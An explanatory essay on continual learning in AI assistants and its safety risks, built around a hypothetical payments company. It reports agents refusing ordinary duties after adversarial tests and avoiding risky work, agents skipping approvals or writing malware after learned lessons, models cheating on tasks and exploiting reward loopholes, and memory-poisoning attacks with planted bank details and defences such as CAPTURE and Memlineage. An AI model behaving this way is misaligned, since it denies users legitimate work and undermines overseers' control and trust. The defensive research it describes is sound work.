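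Imas and colleagues largely accept this. They suggest that agents given grinding work adopt the persona of people who do such work, and they don't claim that the agents are conscious. They reply that the persona could still matter if the agent is judging an insurance claim or shortlisting job applicants. That seems right, and other research supports it. In experiments on Claude, its internal representations of emotion concepts affected how often it flattered users or cheated on tasks, whether or not it feels anything.

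The role-play explanation still matters for predicting when the problem will occur, because if it is correct, the shift should depend on cues that bring the story to mind. The name "Worker C" and a threat of replacement are much stronger cues than a request to rewrite a function. An ordinary coding assistant might show less of the effect, and changing the wording of its instructions might remove it. The experiment did not test either possibility.

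A second difficulty is that some agents' writing showed they knew they were in a study. Imas and colleagues concede that this may limit how far the results apply to real work. It is also unclear which way this awareness biases the results, since an agent that guesses the purpose of the survey might exaggerate its discontent to fit the story or hide it to seem well behaved.

For an operator, the most important objection is that the survey measured attitudes, not actions. Imas and colleagues say that discontented agents might shirk or sabotage their work, and plan to study this. *From Apology to Action* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that models' words predict their actions. It describes four commercial models playing the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. The models' statements about cooperating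 did not always match their next moves, and some followed a conciliatory message with another betrayal. A model's complaints may likewise be a poor guide to whether it will sabotage its work.

### How assistants act when users abuse them

Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistants Respond to Repeated Abuse*, tested whether assistants keep working when a user abuses them. They gave eight models harmless tasks in coding, planning, writing and factual questions. Over five messages, the simulated user moved from a neutral request through frustration and insults to sustained abuse. Each model had 48 of these conversations, half in English and half in Chinese. The table shows how the models responded to the fifth message.

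| Model | Ended the exchange outright | Did some task-related work | Objected to the user's tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 0% | 92% | 75% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 79% | 75% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 17% | 65% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0% | 15% | 98% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 21% | 23% | 15% |
| Qwen3 Max | 27% | 33% | 38% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 31% | 25% | 23% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50% | 13% | 0% |

The two Claude models always offered further help but seldom did any of the task in that reply. An operator who counted only outright refusals would miss this. No model ended a conversation outright in its first three replies, but the eight models together did so in 4 of 384 fourth replies and 62 of 384 fifth replies. In a smaller comparison where the user stayed frustrated but didn't insult the assistant, the models ended only 1 of 64 conversations. That comparison differed in several other ways too, so it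 doesn't prove that the insults were the cause.

Some developers want their models to be able to withdraw from someone who is being abusive, which is not retaliation. Guey and colleagues did not measure retaliation, and they did not measure learning either, because every conversation started afresh. Withdrawal would become a learned hostile disposition if the assistant saved something about the abuse and then withdrew from the next, polite user.

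### How an agent could become over-defensive

Repeated attacks could make an AI behave in a way that looks more like paranoia. For example, an AI agent might refuse its normal duties after a security team puts it through 18 adversarial tests, which are deliberate attempts to make it misbehave. It might then recover for a while and relapse.

One such case would not show how common the problem is. The team also could not be sure that the tests caused the refusals without comparing the agent to an identical one that had not been tested.

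A simpler explanation would be that the old test messages were still in the agent's context window. Eighteen attacks in the window are some evidence that another will come, as in the calculation for the security team's week of tests. The relapse would not require any lasting change either. Reassuring messages could have outweighed the attacks until a new request looked like another one. A summary of the tests in a memory store could have the same effect.

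An operator can check whether the refusals come from the old text or from the agent's weights by giving the agent its normal duties in a new session without that text. If the refusals stop, the cause was in the text and the weights are probably fine. The operator should do this before trying to restore the agent, since it could start refusing again if the old messages are restored too.

### What Tay learned from its users

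Microsoft's chatbot Tay, the best-known case of users corrupting an AI, is weaker evidence than it sounds. Microsoft released Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Within 16 hours it had posted more than 96,000 tweets, some of which were racist or denied the Holocaust, and Microsoft took it offline. In a statement reported by Snopes (2016), the company said some of Tay's responses were inappropriate "as it learns." Many news reports blamed Twitter users for teaching it hatred.

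Much of this required no learning. Users discovered that Tay would repeat whatever they typed after the words "repeat after me," and spread the results. Smerity, in *TayAndYou*, found that many of the replies that drew attention were almost exact copies of older tweets, and concluded that the data behind Tay was toxic before its public release. By Smerity's account, Tay may not have learned from its conversations at all.

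Tay gave some offensive replies when no one had used the repeat command, and the public evidence doesn't show whether these came from its users or its original data. Even if users taught Tay some phrases, that would not mean it had a hostile disposition. New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* points out that calling the bot a neo-Nazi suggests a more coherent ideology than it ever showed.

A hobbyist's account from the same month describes a clearer case of learning. A chatbot became racist a day or two after launch, apparently because of one particularly vitriolic user, according to its logs. The developer left it running to see whether other conversations would correct it. Months later it was much less racist but still occasionally made racist remarks.

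### Telling a learned state from a story about one

Researchers proposed treating AI failures as disorders as early as 2018, and studies now describe models as anxious, addicted or helpless. Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, examined 43 studies that apply psychiatric terms to machines or induce comparable states in them. Most of the studies compared the machine with an identical copy that had not had the same experience, which is the right way to show that the experience caused a change. But none of the studies of models trained on text ruled out that the model was extrapolating from what people write about such experiences.

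Schulz and Scheuber propose a way to test whether a model's answers reflect an anxiety-like state or only continue the text it has read, and they tried it on a well-known experiment. In that experiment, GPT-4 scored higher on an anxiety questionnaire after reading accounts of traumatic events, and its score fell after it then read a relaxation exercise. Schulz and Scheuber asked three models from other developers to predict how a person who had read the same texts would score. The predictions matched both changes in size and direction, so the experiment can't show which explanation is right.

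A researcher could apply the same method to the working-conditions experiment by showing other models a transcript of the rejected summaries and asking how a person in that position would answer the survey. These models would probably predict the loss of faith in the system. They might also predict that a rude manager and unfair pay would cause resentment, which the agents mostly did not show. If they did, the wrong forecast would count against the simplest version of the role-play explanation, though five rejections may just be a much stronger cue than a curt tone.

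When training changes a model's weights, there is no text to show a forecaster. Schulz and Scheuber suggest using a "told copy" instead, a copy of the model from before the training that reads the training history in its context window. If the told copy behaves like the trained model, the training may have had no effect beyond what a description would produce. If it behaves differently, the training probably did something more, provided the copy can use such descriptions on other tasks.

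A lost ability is different from a changed disposition. An assistant that stops fixing database faults may have forgotten how rather than become hostile, so the operator has to check whether it can still do the work.

One part of their scheme needs adapting for an operator. Schulz and Scheuber call a state lasting only if it survives a fresh start with no earlier text, including memory files. But the payments company's assistant loads its memory store every morning, so a suspicious note there has a lasting effect in practice. The company should run the same requests in three settings and compare each with an identical copy that was never mistreated:

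| Where the unwarranted refusals appear | Likely source |
|---|---|
| Only in the original session | The context window |
| In new sessions with the memory store, but not without it | The memory store |
| In new sessions without the memory store | The weights, if instructions, tools and settings are unchanged |

A test for this should repeat each request many times, because a model's responses are partly random. The result could fairly be called a learned paranoid or hostile disposition if the mistreated copy refuses more legitimate requests or retaliates more often than an unmistreated copy, can still do the work, and behaves this way in later sessions with people who had no part in the mistreatment. The operator can then conclude that the assistant is unsafe to use without deciding whether it is playing a role.

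An experiment by Schulz comes closest to showing that treatment can cause a lasting change in a language model's weights. Pairs of identical copies of a small model carried out the same actions and received the same number of rewards, but only one copy's rewards depended on what it did. That copy later learned a new task faster in all sixteen pairs. If each copy were equally likely to learn faster, this would happen about once in 65,000 tries. No text in the input described helplessness, although Schulz has not yet tested a copy given such text for comparison. The copies differed in how fast they learned, with no sign of hostility or suspicion.

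## Choosing what the system may learn

The payments company can prevent some of these problems by deciding, before its assistant has any experience, what kind of learning to allow. It must choose whether lessons are stored in text or in weights, whether people can read them, how much they may change the assistant from the version that evaluators tested, and how many copies receive them. Most of these choices have intermediate options. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* rates the risks as much more severe when learning is both unbounded and opaque, and describes a further risk when many copies share what is learned.

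### Text or weights

Samuel Knoche points out in *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* that an ordinary language model has no mechanism for moving what it reads in its context window into its weights. A lesson stored as text therefore has to be in the window every time the model uses it. This is clumsy, but it makes the lesson easy to undo. If an engineer deletes the note about skipping approval, the assistant goes back to asking for it, provided it hasn't written other notes based on that one.

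An engineer can't simply delete a single lesson from the weights, because training spreads it over many weights that also do other work. The usual remedy is to restore an earlier checkpoint, which discards everything the model has learned since. Low-rank adaptation, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of extra ones, falls between these two options. Transformer compares it to putting a sticky note with your own changes in a cookbook. The engineer can remove the extra weights to get the original model back, but can't read what they have learned or delete one lesson from them.

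Weights are attractive mainly because they can hold far more experience than a context window. According to Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference*, 1 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads) hold at most half an hour of computer work recorded as screenshots. Ten million tokens hold about six hours, and eight months takes 10 billion. If text and audio are enough to represent the work, about 40 million tokens might cover several months.

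Those figures are for raw records, which an assistant doesn't have to keep. In *Prosaic Continual Learning*, HunterJay proposes that after each task it write a few short notes that always load and detailed documentation that it searches when needed. Suppose the context window holds 1 million tokens and the current task needs half of it. An assistant that does ten tasks a day and adds 1,000 tokens of notes for each will fill the other half in 50 days. HunterJay considers this close to a worst case. At 1,000 tokens a day, the space would last 500 days. By then the developer will have released a newer model, which can take over the notes and shorten them.

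Lessons stored in a model's weights don't transfer easily to a new model. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, quoted in *Perspectives on continual learning*, argues that anyone who trains lessons into the weights must start again with each new model or stay one model behind.

The notes have to be good, however, and HunterJay concedes that models are not yet very good at writing or using them. One model, Kimi K2.5, kept bringing up an irrelevant note about apples. The Memory Trap experiments found a more dangerous version of this fault, in which agents applied a lesson about deleting old files to large payments. HunterJay suggests training a model by having it write notes after a task, giving them to fresh copies working on both similar and dissimilar tasks, and rewarding the combined result. A note that interferes with unrelated work would then lower the score. Nobody had tested the idea when the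 post appeared, and it would teach caution only if following the note did damage in some of the dissimilar tasks.

### Whether people can read the lessons

*Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible* describes a way of learning from rewards that leaves a readable record. A model attempts a set of tasks and receives a reward for each. A second model, the optimiser, uses the attempts and rewards to rewrite the first model's instructions. The process then repeats with the best-performing instructions. Because the weights never change, any strategy the system learns should appear in the instructions.

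Biddulph and Carroll tried this on tasks whose reward functions had loopholes. The optimised instructions described in highly readable language how to exploit the loopholes, and deleting those descriptions removed the unwanted behaviour. Cursor's engineers had to infer from a falling rate of edits that their Composer model was asking questions to avoid risky work, whereas in a legible system they might have found a line recommending it.

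Biddulph and Carroll acknowledge that the method doesn't perform as well as training the weights, and that one set of instructions can't practically hold every useful strategy. The method is also still vulnerable to bad feedback. *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?* (2025) warns that small corruptions can carry forward because each round builds on the last.

Plain text can also become hard to read. HunterJay's training scheme penalises long notes, which could lead a model to write in a dense shorthand that only other models can follow. One researcher who answered the survey in *Perspectives on continual learning* worried that there could be too much text for people to review. A reviewer may also understand a note without foreseeing its effect. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, lessons about opening containers and lighting flames made agents more willing to carry out harmful requests,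 and few reviewers would have removed those lessons.

Text is riskier than weights in one respect, because an agent can copy it much more easily. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* describes a possible case in which an agent copies the files that define its personality and starts new agents from them. An agent whose lessons were in its weights would first have to steal the weights, which are large and guarded by developers. The essay still treats opaque memory shared between copies as the greater danger. That seems right for a company that controls where its agents can write files and start programs.

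### How far the system may drift

An agent with no limit on drift will tend to become whatever its job rewards. The same essay compares this to how people who bill by the hour can become less honest about their hours, and people who sell for a living often get better at manipulation. Bounded learning allows some of this change, but only up to a set distance from the tested version. The limit also prevents some useful learning.

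A developer can easily limit the wrong thing. The payments company could cap the memory store at 200 lines without meaningfully limiting the agent's behaviour. In Liang and colleagues' payment scenario, one short note was enough to change what the agent did. Keeping the weights fixed doesn't prevent this either, since those agents' weights never changed.

A better limit applies to what the assistant does. For example, the company could require that the assistant's rate of unsafe actions on a fixed set of tasks stay within one percentage point of the tested version's rate. The company could also enforce some rules outside the assistant, where learning can't change them. If the payment software requires a second person's approval for large transfers, the assistant can't skip that step, whatever it learns about the engineers' impatience. Developers can also limit how far training moves the weights,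 though this has its own difficulties.

Bounded learning is also easier to undo, for practical as well as technical reasons. An operator who has a copy of the tested version can nearly always go back to it. But after a year of unbounded learning, the tested version may be so much less useful than the current one that the operator is unwilling to return to it, and may keep a suspect system running for another week while someone investigates.

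### One copy or all of them

When each copy of an assistant learns privately, a harmful lesson affects only the copy that learned it. Suppose 100 teams each have a copy, and each copy has a one in a thousand chance per day of picking up a harmful lesson. The company should expect one newly affected copy every ten days. If the teams instead share one memory store, and any harmful lesson in it affects everyone, the chance that the store picks one up is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5% a day, and each time it reaches all 100 copies. That is an average of 9.5 affected copies a day, about 95 times as many as with private learning.

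The calculation doesn't apply to Cursor's shared learning, which pools data from many users. Jackson and colleagues collect billions of tokens of interactions for each update, partly because the signal from users is so noisy that training needs large batches. One vindictive user therefore has little effect. But pooling doesn't correct a bias that most users share, such as a preference for assistants that don't ask questions, and the biased update reaches everyone at once.

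Sharing has benefits besides speed. When one team teaches the system a lesson, the other 99 don't have to, and an evaluator can test one system instead of 100. Gabe Goodhart, quoted in IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory*, says that fixed weights help people trust a model because what worked yesterday should work today, and that one that keeps learning could behave differently for different users. Private learning increases these differences by design, but it protects confidential information, which a shared store can carry from one customer to another.

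If a shared lesson is a note in a central store and nobody has built on it, deleting the note undoes the lesson. More often, copies that read the note will have written their own notes based on it within days. A company that wants some of the benefit of sharing could keep new lessons private until someone has checked them.

### The case for readable, bounded text

For an ordinary business, these considerations favour learning through text that people can read, with limits on what the assistant may do and little sharing. Such a system can still learn the team's conventions and stop repeating mistakes. Dean Ball, also quoted in *Perspectives on continual learning*, reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 would look through earlier projects on the machine and recall, for example, that a dataset had needed an extra processing step two months before. Ball thought this was hard to distinguish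 from what an engineer learns on the job.

The argument depends on being able to find a bad lesson and remove it without losing the good ones. An operator who never looks at the memory store gets much less of this advantage. The argument doesn't require text to be harmless, and the Memory Trap results show that text can do harm.

Researchers disagree about where the technology is going. The survey had only ten respondents, one of whom kept their answers private, and all the answers fell on the same side of the midpoint for just 3 of its 18 numerical questions. Respondents were generally sceptical that safety researchers could steer the field towards safer kinds of learning. One argued that if one way of learning works better, developers will find it anyway.

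### Byrnes's argument for changing weights

Steven Byrnes (2026) argues in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* that text will never be enough for the most ambitious kind of learning. He distinguishes keeping track of information, such as a user's favourite colour, which a database can record, from building new knowledge. No set of notes given to a 15-year-old could replace the 20 years it takes to become a leading expert in a field, because experts develop new ways of thinking and then build others on top of them.

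To support this, Byrnes imagines sealing a country's worth of human geniuses in a data centre for the equivalent of 100 years, with a virtual world to live in. They would come out with new sciences and new schools of philosophy. Language models in their place, with fixed weights and very long context windows, could make progress only by working with whole fields that were absent from their training. Byrnes asks whether a model could understand, criticise and extend a science unlike anything in its training data if its context window held a giant textbook on the subject, and he answers "absolutely not."

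One objection is that a model could learn during training how to learn, and then do so inside its context window with its weights fixed. Byrnes imagines a network that learns a video game over a million rounds, changing its weights as it goes, while a second network trains to imitate it. If the second network's weights are then frozen, it can keep imitating the first only by reproducing, with fixed weights, everything the first achieves by changing its own. Byrnes doubts that a real network could do this except over a small number of steps, though an ideal imitator that could search through every possible program might.

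The textbook is the weakest part of the argument, because Byrnes offers only an opinion about what would happen, not an experiment. The claim is also limited, since Byrnes doesn't conclude that language models are unintelligent or can't reach superintelligence. A model with fixed weights might still solve a famous old problem using concepts it acquired in training, because that doesn't require a series of new fields that build on one another. One reader objected that a system able to fill its database with the contents of a thousand unwritten textbooks would surely be learning. Byrnes didn't mind people calling that continual learning, but maintained the distinction.

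The payments company can accept all of this and keep its text files, because it doesn't need its assistant to found a new science. A cancer laboratory may need that. If Byrnes is right, the laboratory has to choose between safer learning and the discoveries it wants, and better note-taking won't remove the conflict. Weight learning is also advancing. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Downes (2026) suggests that the recent experiment with a self-editing model could come to be seen as a turning point. In the test Downes describes, though, the model repaired a deliberately broken version of itself, which is far from building new fields of knowledge.

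### Keeping the learner inside

A developer that wants the benefits of open-ended learning can let a system learn freely inside the company and sell only frozen copies of it. The developer periodically saves a snapshot, tests it thoroughly and releases it in place of the previous one. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* considers this a plausible path for AI companies, perhaps with direct access to the learning system for a few trusted partners working on hard research problems. Customers could still have their copies learn, within limits, through text.

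With this arrangement, one evaluation again covers every customer, which restores much of what continual learning takes away from the tester. But each update has to wait for its evaluation. If a thorough evaluation takes three weeks, customers always use a system at least three weeks behind the learner. Cursor uses the same arrangement with a five-hour cycle, which is too short for weeks of expert probing.

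The arrangement protects customers better than it protects the developer. The untested system now works inside the company, possibly with access to its code and computers, and may learn about the company's safeguards. The essay warns that a learner with access to such information is more likely to find ways around the safeguards. *Perspectives on continual learning* reports Byrnes's more basic worry that people can't reliably bind their future selves, and that a well-behaved AI that keeps learning would have the same difficulty. A fresh copy of the original AI could watch over the changed one, but Byrnes regards such tricks as far from a guarantee.

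Competition could also undo the compromise. If other groups release much more capable open models that learn without limits, commercial developers will be under pressure to match them.

A smaller problem for the customer is that the new snapshot may interpret existing notes differently. The payments company's notes were written for the old snapshot, and one that the old model treated as a minor preference could become a firm rule. The company should therefore test the new model with the existing memory store before switching.

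### How often to reset

An operator can also limit how long learning accumulates by restoring the system to a tested snapshot every *T* days. A shorter interval discards more useful learning but leaves less time for a harmful disposition to appear and do damage. The operator can weigh the two with a simple model.

Suppose that after *t* days the assistant's learning is worth *G*(1 − *e*^(−*t*/*τ*)) a day. The value rises quickly at first and levels off near *G*, and *τ* sets how long that takes. The average daily value over the whole interval of *T* days is *G*[1 − (*τ*/*T*)(1 − *e*^(−*T*/*τ*))].

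Suppose also that on any day a harmful disposition starts with a small probability *λ*, and then costs *H* a day until the reset. The chance that one starts during the interval is about *λT*. On average it starts halfway through and lasts *T*/2 days, so the expected cost per interval is *λT* × *H* × *T*/2. Dividing by *T* days gives *λHT*/2 a day, and therefore

average net value ≈ *G*[1 − (*τ*/*T*)(1 − *e*^(−*T*/*τ*))] − *λHT*/2.

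Suppose the payments company has these invented figures, with money in thousands of dollars: *G* = 10, *τ* = 10 days, *λ* = 0.001 and *H* = 400.

| Days between resets | Learning, per day | Expected harm, per day | Net value, per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 3.7 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 15 | 4.8 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| 20 | 5.7 | 4.0 | 1.7 |
| 30 | 6.8 | 6.0 | 0.8 |

The best interval is about 15 days. With a daily reset, the assistant forgets nearly everything before it becomes useful, and the net value is only 0.3. With long intervals, the learning levels off near 10 but the expected harm keeps growing in proportion to *T*. Past about 37 days, the company would do better with an assistant that never learned. The exact choice matters little between 10 and 20 days, which helps because nobody will know *λ* or *H* precisely.

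For very short intervals, the formula is approximately (*T*/2)(*G*/*τ* − *λH*). Learning is therefore worthwhile only if *G*/*τ* is greater than *λH*. Here *G*/*τ* is 1 and *λH* is 0.4. If the harm were 1,000 a day or more, learning would not be worthwhile at any interval.

If the company notices every harmful disposition within two days and resets at once, the expected harm stays below 0.8 a day however long the interval between scheduled resets is. The net value of a 30-day interval rises from 0.8 to about 6.1, but the company would do best to drop scheduled resets entirely, for a net value of about 9. If its monitoring misses a quarter of cases, it needs scheduled resets again, and the best interval is about six weeks, with a net value of about 5.

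The model leaves out some practical problems. It treats every day as equally risky, but the models that trained on self-made exercises became less safe step by step, which favours shorter intervals between resets. It also assumes that a reset removes the cause. If the engineers still dislike confirmations, they may teach the assistant to skip them again by the following afternoon. The company could lose less in each reset by reloading lessons that someone has checked, though a harmful lesson that passed the check would come back too. The company also needs a clean snapshot to reset to, which can be hard to choose.

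The model is no longer useful when a catastrophe is possible. Suppose each day with a harmful disposition also carries a small chance of losing $5 billion of customers' money. If the chance is 1 in 100,000, it adds 50 to *H*, and the best interval shortens from about 15 days to about 13. If it is 1 in 1,000, it adds 5,000, and no interval is worthwhile. The company has no data that could distinguish these two cases. An average is also of little use if the first bad interval would bankrupt the company, since a reset restores the old assistant but doesn't recover the money. For actions that could cause such a loss, the company needs a safeguard that works from the first day, such as a requirement for a second person's approval that nothing the assistant learns can remove.

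## Screening experience and approving updates

The payments company has now chosen what kind of learning to allow. It still needs to screen each lesson before the assistant stores it or trains on it, and to test the changed assistant before engineers use it. Screening can keep a planted bank account number out of the memory store, but only a test of the whole assistant will show that forty reasonable notes have together taught it to stop asking for approval.

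### Telling a change of mind from a planted one

Suppose the assistant has recorded that an engineer likes detailed explanations. Six weeks later it reads a sentence saying that the engineer now wants short summaries with no code. Hossain, Shayoni and Morol (2026), in *CAPTURE*, point out that the same sentence could have several causes. The engineer may have moved into management, may want brevity only in morning meetings, or may be being sarcastic about a long answer. An attacker may have planted the sentence in a file the assistant opened.

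Two simple rules are to believe the newest statement, or to believe only what arrives in the user's own messages. Hossain and colleagues prove a limit on any rule that considers only how long ago something last confirmed the old belief and which channel the new claim came through:

share of planted claims accepted + share of genuine changes rejected ≥ 1 − *δ*

Here *δ* measures how well those two clues separate genuine claims from planted ones when the attacker imitates a genuine claim as closely as possible. It is 1 if planted claims never look like genuine ones and 0 if they always do. If *δ* is 0.3, a rule that accepts only 10% of planted claims must reject at least 60% of genuine claims.

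The CAPTURE system uses the conversation history. A small language model extracts each claim about the user, and a trained classifier decides what to do with it. The researchers tested the system on 480 synthetic conversations, some containing genuine changes of preference and others planted ones.

| Method | Attacks that succeeded | Genuine changes followed | Harmless remarks wrongly stored |
|---|---|---|---|
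| No memory | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Favour the newest statement | 51.6% | 85.7% | 41.2% |
| Believe only the user's own messages | 20.0% | 74.1% | 19.6% |
| CAPTURE | 11.5% | 83.5% | 8.9% |

Hossain and colleagues conclude that if an agent trusts its memory, anyone who reaches that memory can rewrite the agent, while "one that distrusts it stops learning." The second claim is literally true only of the assistant with no memory. Under the rule of accepting only the user's messages, an assistant still follows about three quarters of genuine changes, so in practice too much distrust reduces learning rather than stopping it.

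An attacker can also get past that rule if the user pastes a passage from a contaminated document into the conversation, because the passage then arrives as the user's own message. Attacks of this kind succeeded 43.6% of the time against the rule and 17.5% of the time against CAPTURE. When the planted text came directly from a document, the rule did slightly better than CAPTURE, with attacks succeeding 4.8% of the time compared with 7.0%.

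CAPTURE's advantage shrinks when the attacker prepares. An attacker who had the classifier's weights and tried 32 wordings of each claim succeeded 24.7% of the time against CAPTURE and 22.1% against the simple rule, a difference that could be chance. Twelve outside testers without that access succeeded 18.3% of the time. Much of CAPTURE's gain comes from training on labelled examples. A simpler classifier with the same training held the attack success rate to 15.9%, so an operator could get most of the benefit without CAPTURE's more elaborate design, which adds about 0.6 seconds to each turn.

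### Storing a doubtful lesson safely

CAPTURE's classifier can do more than accept or reject a claim. It can keep the old belief, add a new one or replace the old one, but it can also limit a belief to one setting, quarantine the claim or ask the user.

A quarantined claim stays in the memory store, but the assistant cannot retrieve it, so it cannot affect any answer. Its weight after *t* days is *e*^(−0.135*t*), and the system deletes it when the weight falls to 0.15, which takes about 14 days. If further evidence supports the claim before then, the system releases it. A genuine change may therefore take effect late, and the rule that favours the newest statement adapted faster than CAPTURE.

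Asking the user is more powerful than any of the silent options because it brings in new information. But frequent questions annoy people, so Hossain and colleagues set the system to ask at most once in twelve interactions. The payments company's engineers already dislike confirmations, and if the assistant asks too often, they may start approving everything.

Ordinary beliefs also lose weight without confirmation, at different rates. After nine days, a goal for one session keeps about 1% of its weight, a preference for one project about 41%, and a lasting trait about 91%, before a further adjustment that the system learns. Replacing a lasting trait takes repeated strong evidence, so one sentence cannot do it.

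Limiting a lesson to one setting is the most relevant option for the assistant that learned to skip approval when it reset the test database. When a simulated user's preference depended on the situation, CAPTURE correctly narrowed its belief about that preference 71% of the time, compared with 4% for a system that replaced old beliefs with new ones. However, an assistant may still apply a narrow note too broadly. In the Memory Trap experiments, even the more carefully worded notes usually led to unsafe actions. The company should therefore enforce the limit in software, for example by loading the note only in sessions connected to the test database.

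In CAPTURE, a separate program scores the risk of each possible answer, and nothing in the memory store can change how much risk the program allows. When the researchers removed this limit, attacks on safety rules succeeded three times as often.

All of these figures come from conversations that language models wrote. To get more natural data, the researchers had 40 people use an assistant for two to three weeks, then inserted attacks into copies of their histories. CAPTURE's answers still beat those of the strongest simple method, though the lead fell from 5.4 percentage points to 4.5. Because the researchers wrote the attacks themselves, this result is better evidence that the system follows real preferences than that it resists real attackers.

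### Following a lesson back to its source

Recording where a note came from is hard because an assistant rewrites what it reads. Suppose an attacker publishes a web page with false bank details for one of the payments company's suppliers. The assistant summarises the page in March and copies the details into its supplier notes in April. When an engineer asks it to pay the supplier in May, the details are in a note that the assistant wrote itself and that doesn't mention the web page.

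Ouyang and Hou (2026), in *Memlineage*, describe a system that keeps this history. Each entry carries a digital signature, which proves who or what wrote it, and a list of the earlier entries that were in the context window at the time. The system gives each source a risk level, from 0 for the user's own instructions to 3 for outside material such as web pages. It also estimates how strongly each earlier entry *p* influenced the new entry *c*, as a number *w*(*p*, *c*) between 0 and 1. The new entry then takes the highest risk level among the entries that influenced it by more than a threshold *τ*:

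risk(*c*) = max{ risk(*p*) : *w*(*p*, *c*) > *τ* }

The March summary inherits the web page's level of 3, and the April note inherits it from the summary. The assistant may still use the note to answer questions about the supplier. But if it tries to make a payment, send an email or run code based on the note, a separate program blocks the action. The program can also ask the user, or replace the suspect account number with one from a trusted bill.

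In scripted tests, signatures alone stopped an attack that used an unknown author but missed two in which the note carried a valid signature. The full system stopped all three. Because the attacks followed a fixed script, these tests show only that the mechanism works as designed. Ouyang and Hou also ran live models in a two-session version of the supplier problem. GPT-5.3-Codex took the harmful action in 5 of 20 trials without the defence and in none of 20 with it. With so few trials, the result with the defence is compatible with a true rate as high as 16%.

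A further test used six banking tasks and an agent deliberately set up to trust instructions in its files. All six attacks succeeded without the defence, and none did with it. With outright refusal, the agent completed the user's own task in only two of the six cases. Replacing the suspect details with trusted ones raised this to four, so how a system responds to a doubtful source affects how useful it remains.

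The weak point is the estimate of influence. Suppose a judging model rates the first rewrite's influence at 0.9 and multiplies the rating by 0.7 for each later one. The fifth rewrite gets 0.9 × 0.7⁴, or about 0.22. If the threshold is 0.3, the system then stops linking the note to the web page and treats the note as trusted. The operator can avoid this by giving everything in the context window an influence of 1, but then the system will mark many notes as risky because an unrelated web page was in the context window.

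By default, the system also trusts a note with no recorded ancestors. A stricter setting refuses sensitive actions based on such notes, but also refuses legitimate instructions that the user stored directly. For payments, the stricter setting seems right, since the user can confirm the instruction.

### True lessons from honest users

Neither system would have stopped the note about skipping approval. The note recorded an honest engineer's actual preference, so it would pass a test of authenticity, and Ouyang and Hou's system assigns the lowest risk to the user's own words. Most of the failures in the earlier experiments were of this kind. Checking sources protects against attackers but does little to stop the assistant from applying true lessons too widely.

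Shao and colleagues tried a simple remedy for this second problem. They told the agent that its memories were "for reference only" and that it must decide independently in the current context. They tested this instruction on the coding agent that had become more willing to write malicious software after saving strategies from ordinary work.

| | Before learning | After learning | After learning, with the instruction |
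|---|---|---|---|
| Refused the request | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Attack succeeded | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |

The agent's refusal rate had fallen by 45 percentage points, and the instruction restored 12.5 of them, or about 28%. It also reversed about 38% of the rise in successful attacks. Where a misleading history rewarded bad service, it lowered the average rate of unsafe choices from 71.8% to 51.4%. Adding such an instruction is worthwhile, provided the agent still follows the useful lessons it has learned. But an agent that produces working malware for 13% of malicious requests is not safe to deploy.

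Agents also save tools, small programs they can run again later, and these need screening as much as notes do. Shao and colleagues gave agents a harmless task, such as unpacking an archive, and then a similar one in which the archive might contain a trap. Many agents wrote a tool for the first task and reused it in the second. Across eight models, agents behaved unsafely in the second task 65.5% of the time on average. In some cases the tool had a security hole, and in others the agent used a sound tool without the necessary checks.

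Agents did worse with tools from the internet. The researchers hid malicious code in copies of popular software projects and asked agents to turn the projects into tools. The most cautious of six models refused only 7.3% of the time. Telling it to assess each project's safety first raised that to 69.0%, a much larger improvement than the reference-only instruction produced for memories. It still failed to refuse nearly a third of the malicious projects. Shao and colleagues recommend scanning a tool's code before saving it and again before each new use, but they did not test this.

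### Whether to learn from rejected work

For a memory store, it is mostly sound to save nothing about an output that a user or a safety filter has rejected. If the assistant writes no note about a blocked action, later sessions have no record of it to copy, but they also can't learn from the mistake.

Discarding bad examples can backfire when training a model's weights, as Cursor found when it dropped those in which its Composer model issued broken commands. The training makes actions with high rewards more likely and actions with low rewards less likely. Suppose a success gets a reward of 1, a failure gets −1, and the model succeeds at a certain kind of task 20% of the time. An honest attempt then has an average reward of 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. Discarding a broken command has the same effect as giving it a reward of 0. Training therefore makes honest attempts less likely, and broken commands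 take up a growing share of what the model does.

Cursor could fix this by counting broken commands as failures, but a safety filter creates a harder problem. If the developer discards the outputs that the filter blocks, the model may produce more of them. If the developer penalises the blocked outputs, the model may learn to write harmful outputs that the filter misses. A developer who uses a filter's decisions in training should therefore keep a second filter, or a sample of human judgments, that never affects the rewards.

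### Approving the changed system

Even with good screening, the company needs to decide whether the assistant that results from all these lessons should replace the current one. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) sets out a procedure for making this decision. It applies to new notes, instructions and tools, and could extend to new weights.

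The company first freezes the changed assistant, so that it tests exactly what it will release. It then runs the assistant on tasks that played no part in producing the change. The assistant has to beat the current version on a main goal, such as the share of its code that engineers keep. It must also score within a set margin of an older reference version on each protected ability, such as asking before it makes a payment. Some requirements allow no trade-off, so a better coding score cannot make up for a change that gives the assistant access to customer data it should not have.

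If an updated assistant passes its tests, the company releases it to a small share of users, perhaps with fewer permissions. The company doesn't let it learn during this trial, because it would then be watching a different system from the one it tested. For an assistant that can move money, Lonkar suggests either letting it only propose actions or requiring approval for each one. The company makes the new version permanent if it meets conditions set before the trial.

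The company also needs an evaluator to score thousands of tasks, and it will usually be a program or another language model. Such an evaluator may be too generous to the new version, for example because it likes longer answers. Lonkar therefore has the company compare the evaluator with a more trustworthy judge, such as a panel of people, on a separate sample of tasks. The company then calculates a cautious estimate of the real improvement:

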